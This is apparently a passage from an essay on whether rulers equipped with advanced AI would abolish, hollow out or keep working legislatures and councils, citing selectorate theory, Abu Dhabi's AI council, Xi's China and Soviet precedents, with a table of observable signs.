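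Selectorate theory gives a rough idea of how much these people could demand. In the earlier example, the ruler's ten supporters were cheap because 990 others could replace them. In another invented example, only 20 people in the country understand the systems well enough to run them, and the ruler needs ten. A challenger can promise each of them 10, but each has only a 1 in 2 chance of staying in the challenger's group, so the ruler must pay each of his ten supporters 5 to match the offer. That costs 50 and leaves him with 50, compared with the 90 he kept when he needed 100 ordinary supporters. A ruler could need fewer people and still end up poorer if those people were hard to replace. AI that could maintain itself would remove this problem.

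Some rulers already bring the suppliers of AI into government. The emirate of Abu Dhabi formed an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council in January 2024. Its members include the chief executive of the AI company G42 and the chair of the defence group EDGE, according to Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council*. The council makes policy on AI research and investment. It gives these executives regular access to the leadership, but there is no sign that they could use that access to restrain the ruler.

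Kaire thinks Xi is trying to keep China's new elite dependent on him. One of Xi's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state has promoted companies that share Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Business leaders who owe their success to Xi could become another base of support and make him less dependent on the party's old elite. Kaire adds that nobody yet knows how far this will go.

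Such people would have reason to demand a council of their own, because they face the same commitment problem as any other ally. A ruler who has promised an engineer a fortune can break the promise once someone else has learned the job. A council would let the engineers compare how he treated each of them and threaten to strike together.

Several things could prevent this. A ruler could buy from rival companies, so that none was essential. Foreign suppliers could rely on contracts and their own governments, and might not want seats. Engineers able to stop the machines might not be able to put someone else in charge, so they might get higher pay without any share in decisions.

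The case for a council is stronger if power ends up with a group. Hadshar suggests in *New 80k problem profile* that it is hard for one person to end up in charge without seizing power outright. If power concentrates gradually instead, it may end up with a handful of company heads and officials, none of whom can dominate the rest. They would need a way to divide the benefits and keep watch on one another, as Stalin's successors did in 1953. They would probably share power through a new committee rather than the old parliament or ruling party.

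### Three outcomes and how to recognise them

The ruler could abolish an institution, leave it hollow, or keep it working. The outcome can differ between institutions in the same country. Traoré abolished Burkina Faso's parties but kept an assembly, and an AI-supported ruler might have a working council of technologists alongside a hollow parliament.

A ruler with advanced AI seems most likely to keep legislatures and elections but take away any real power they have. Most of the reasons for giving them that power would weaken, but the ruler would gain little by closing them. No such ruler exists, so this is a judgement based on the reasoning above.

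In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described how it might happen in a democracy. In her scenario, there is no coup and people keep their votes. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI, and the candidates compete over who will hand out the most money. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. An autocrat would have less to change, because elections under autocracy already leave most of these decisions to the ruler.

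A parliament could also lose influence while keeping all its legal powers, if the important work moved to systems it could not oversee. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six surveillance, policing and targeting systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. It finds that systems under executive control, particularly in the army and security services, often escape formal oversight. It calls accountability procedures that nobody meaningfully enforces "symbolic safeguards".

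The table lists what an observer could look for.

| | Abolished | Hollow | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | None | Short, or only when the ruler calls them | Regular, even when the ruler would rather not meet |
| Recorded votes | None | Unanimous or nearly so | Divided, and the ruler sometimes loses |
| Bills | The ruler issues decrees | Pass unchanged or with harmless edits | Members change or block parts the ruler wants |
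| Removals | The ruler dismisses whom he likes | Members approve dismissals afterwards | Members can remove ministers, or the ruler, under the rules |
| Oversight of AI | None | Members receive reports | Members can question the operators and refuse funds |
| Past example | Parties in Burkina Faso, 2026 | The Politburo in 1940 | The Soviet party leadership in 1964 |

A ruler could fake some of these signs. North Korea now reports that a tiny share of votes went against its candidates, and a government could just as easily arrange a few dissenting votes in parliament. AI would also make it easy to produce as many speeches, questions and amendments as a ruler wanted, so counting them would become a poor way to measure what a legislature does.

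A lack of conflict can also mislead observers. If members are powerful, the ruler may consult them beforehand and submit only bills they will accept, so their votes will look as unanimous as those of a powerless parliament. Refusals are harder to fake when they deny the ruler something he clearly wanted, such as control over the army's machines or another term in office. Even then, observers would have to check whether the members who refused still had their seats a year later.
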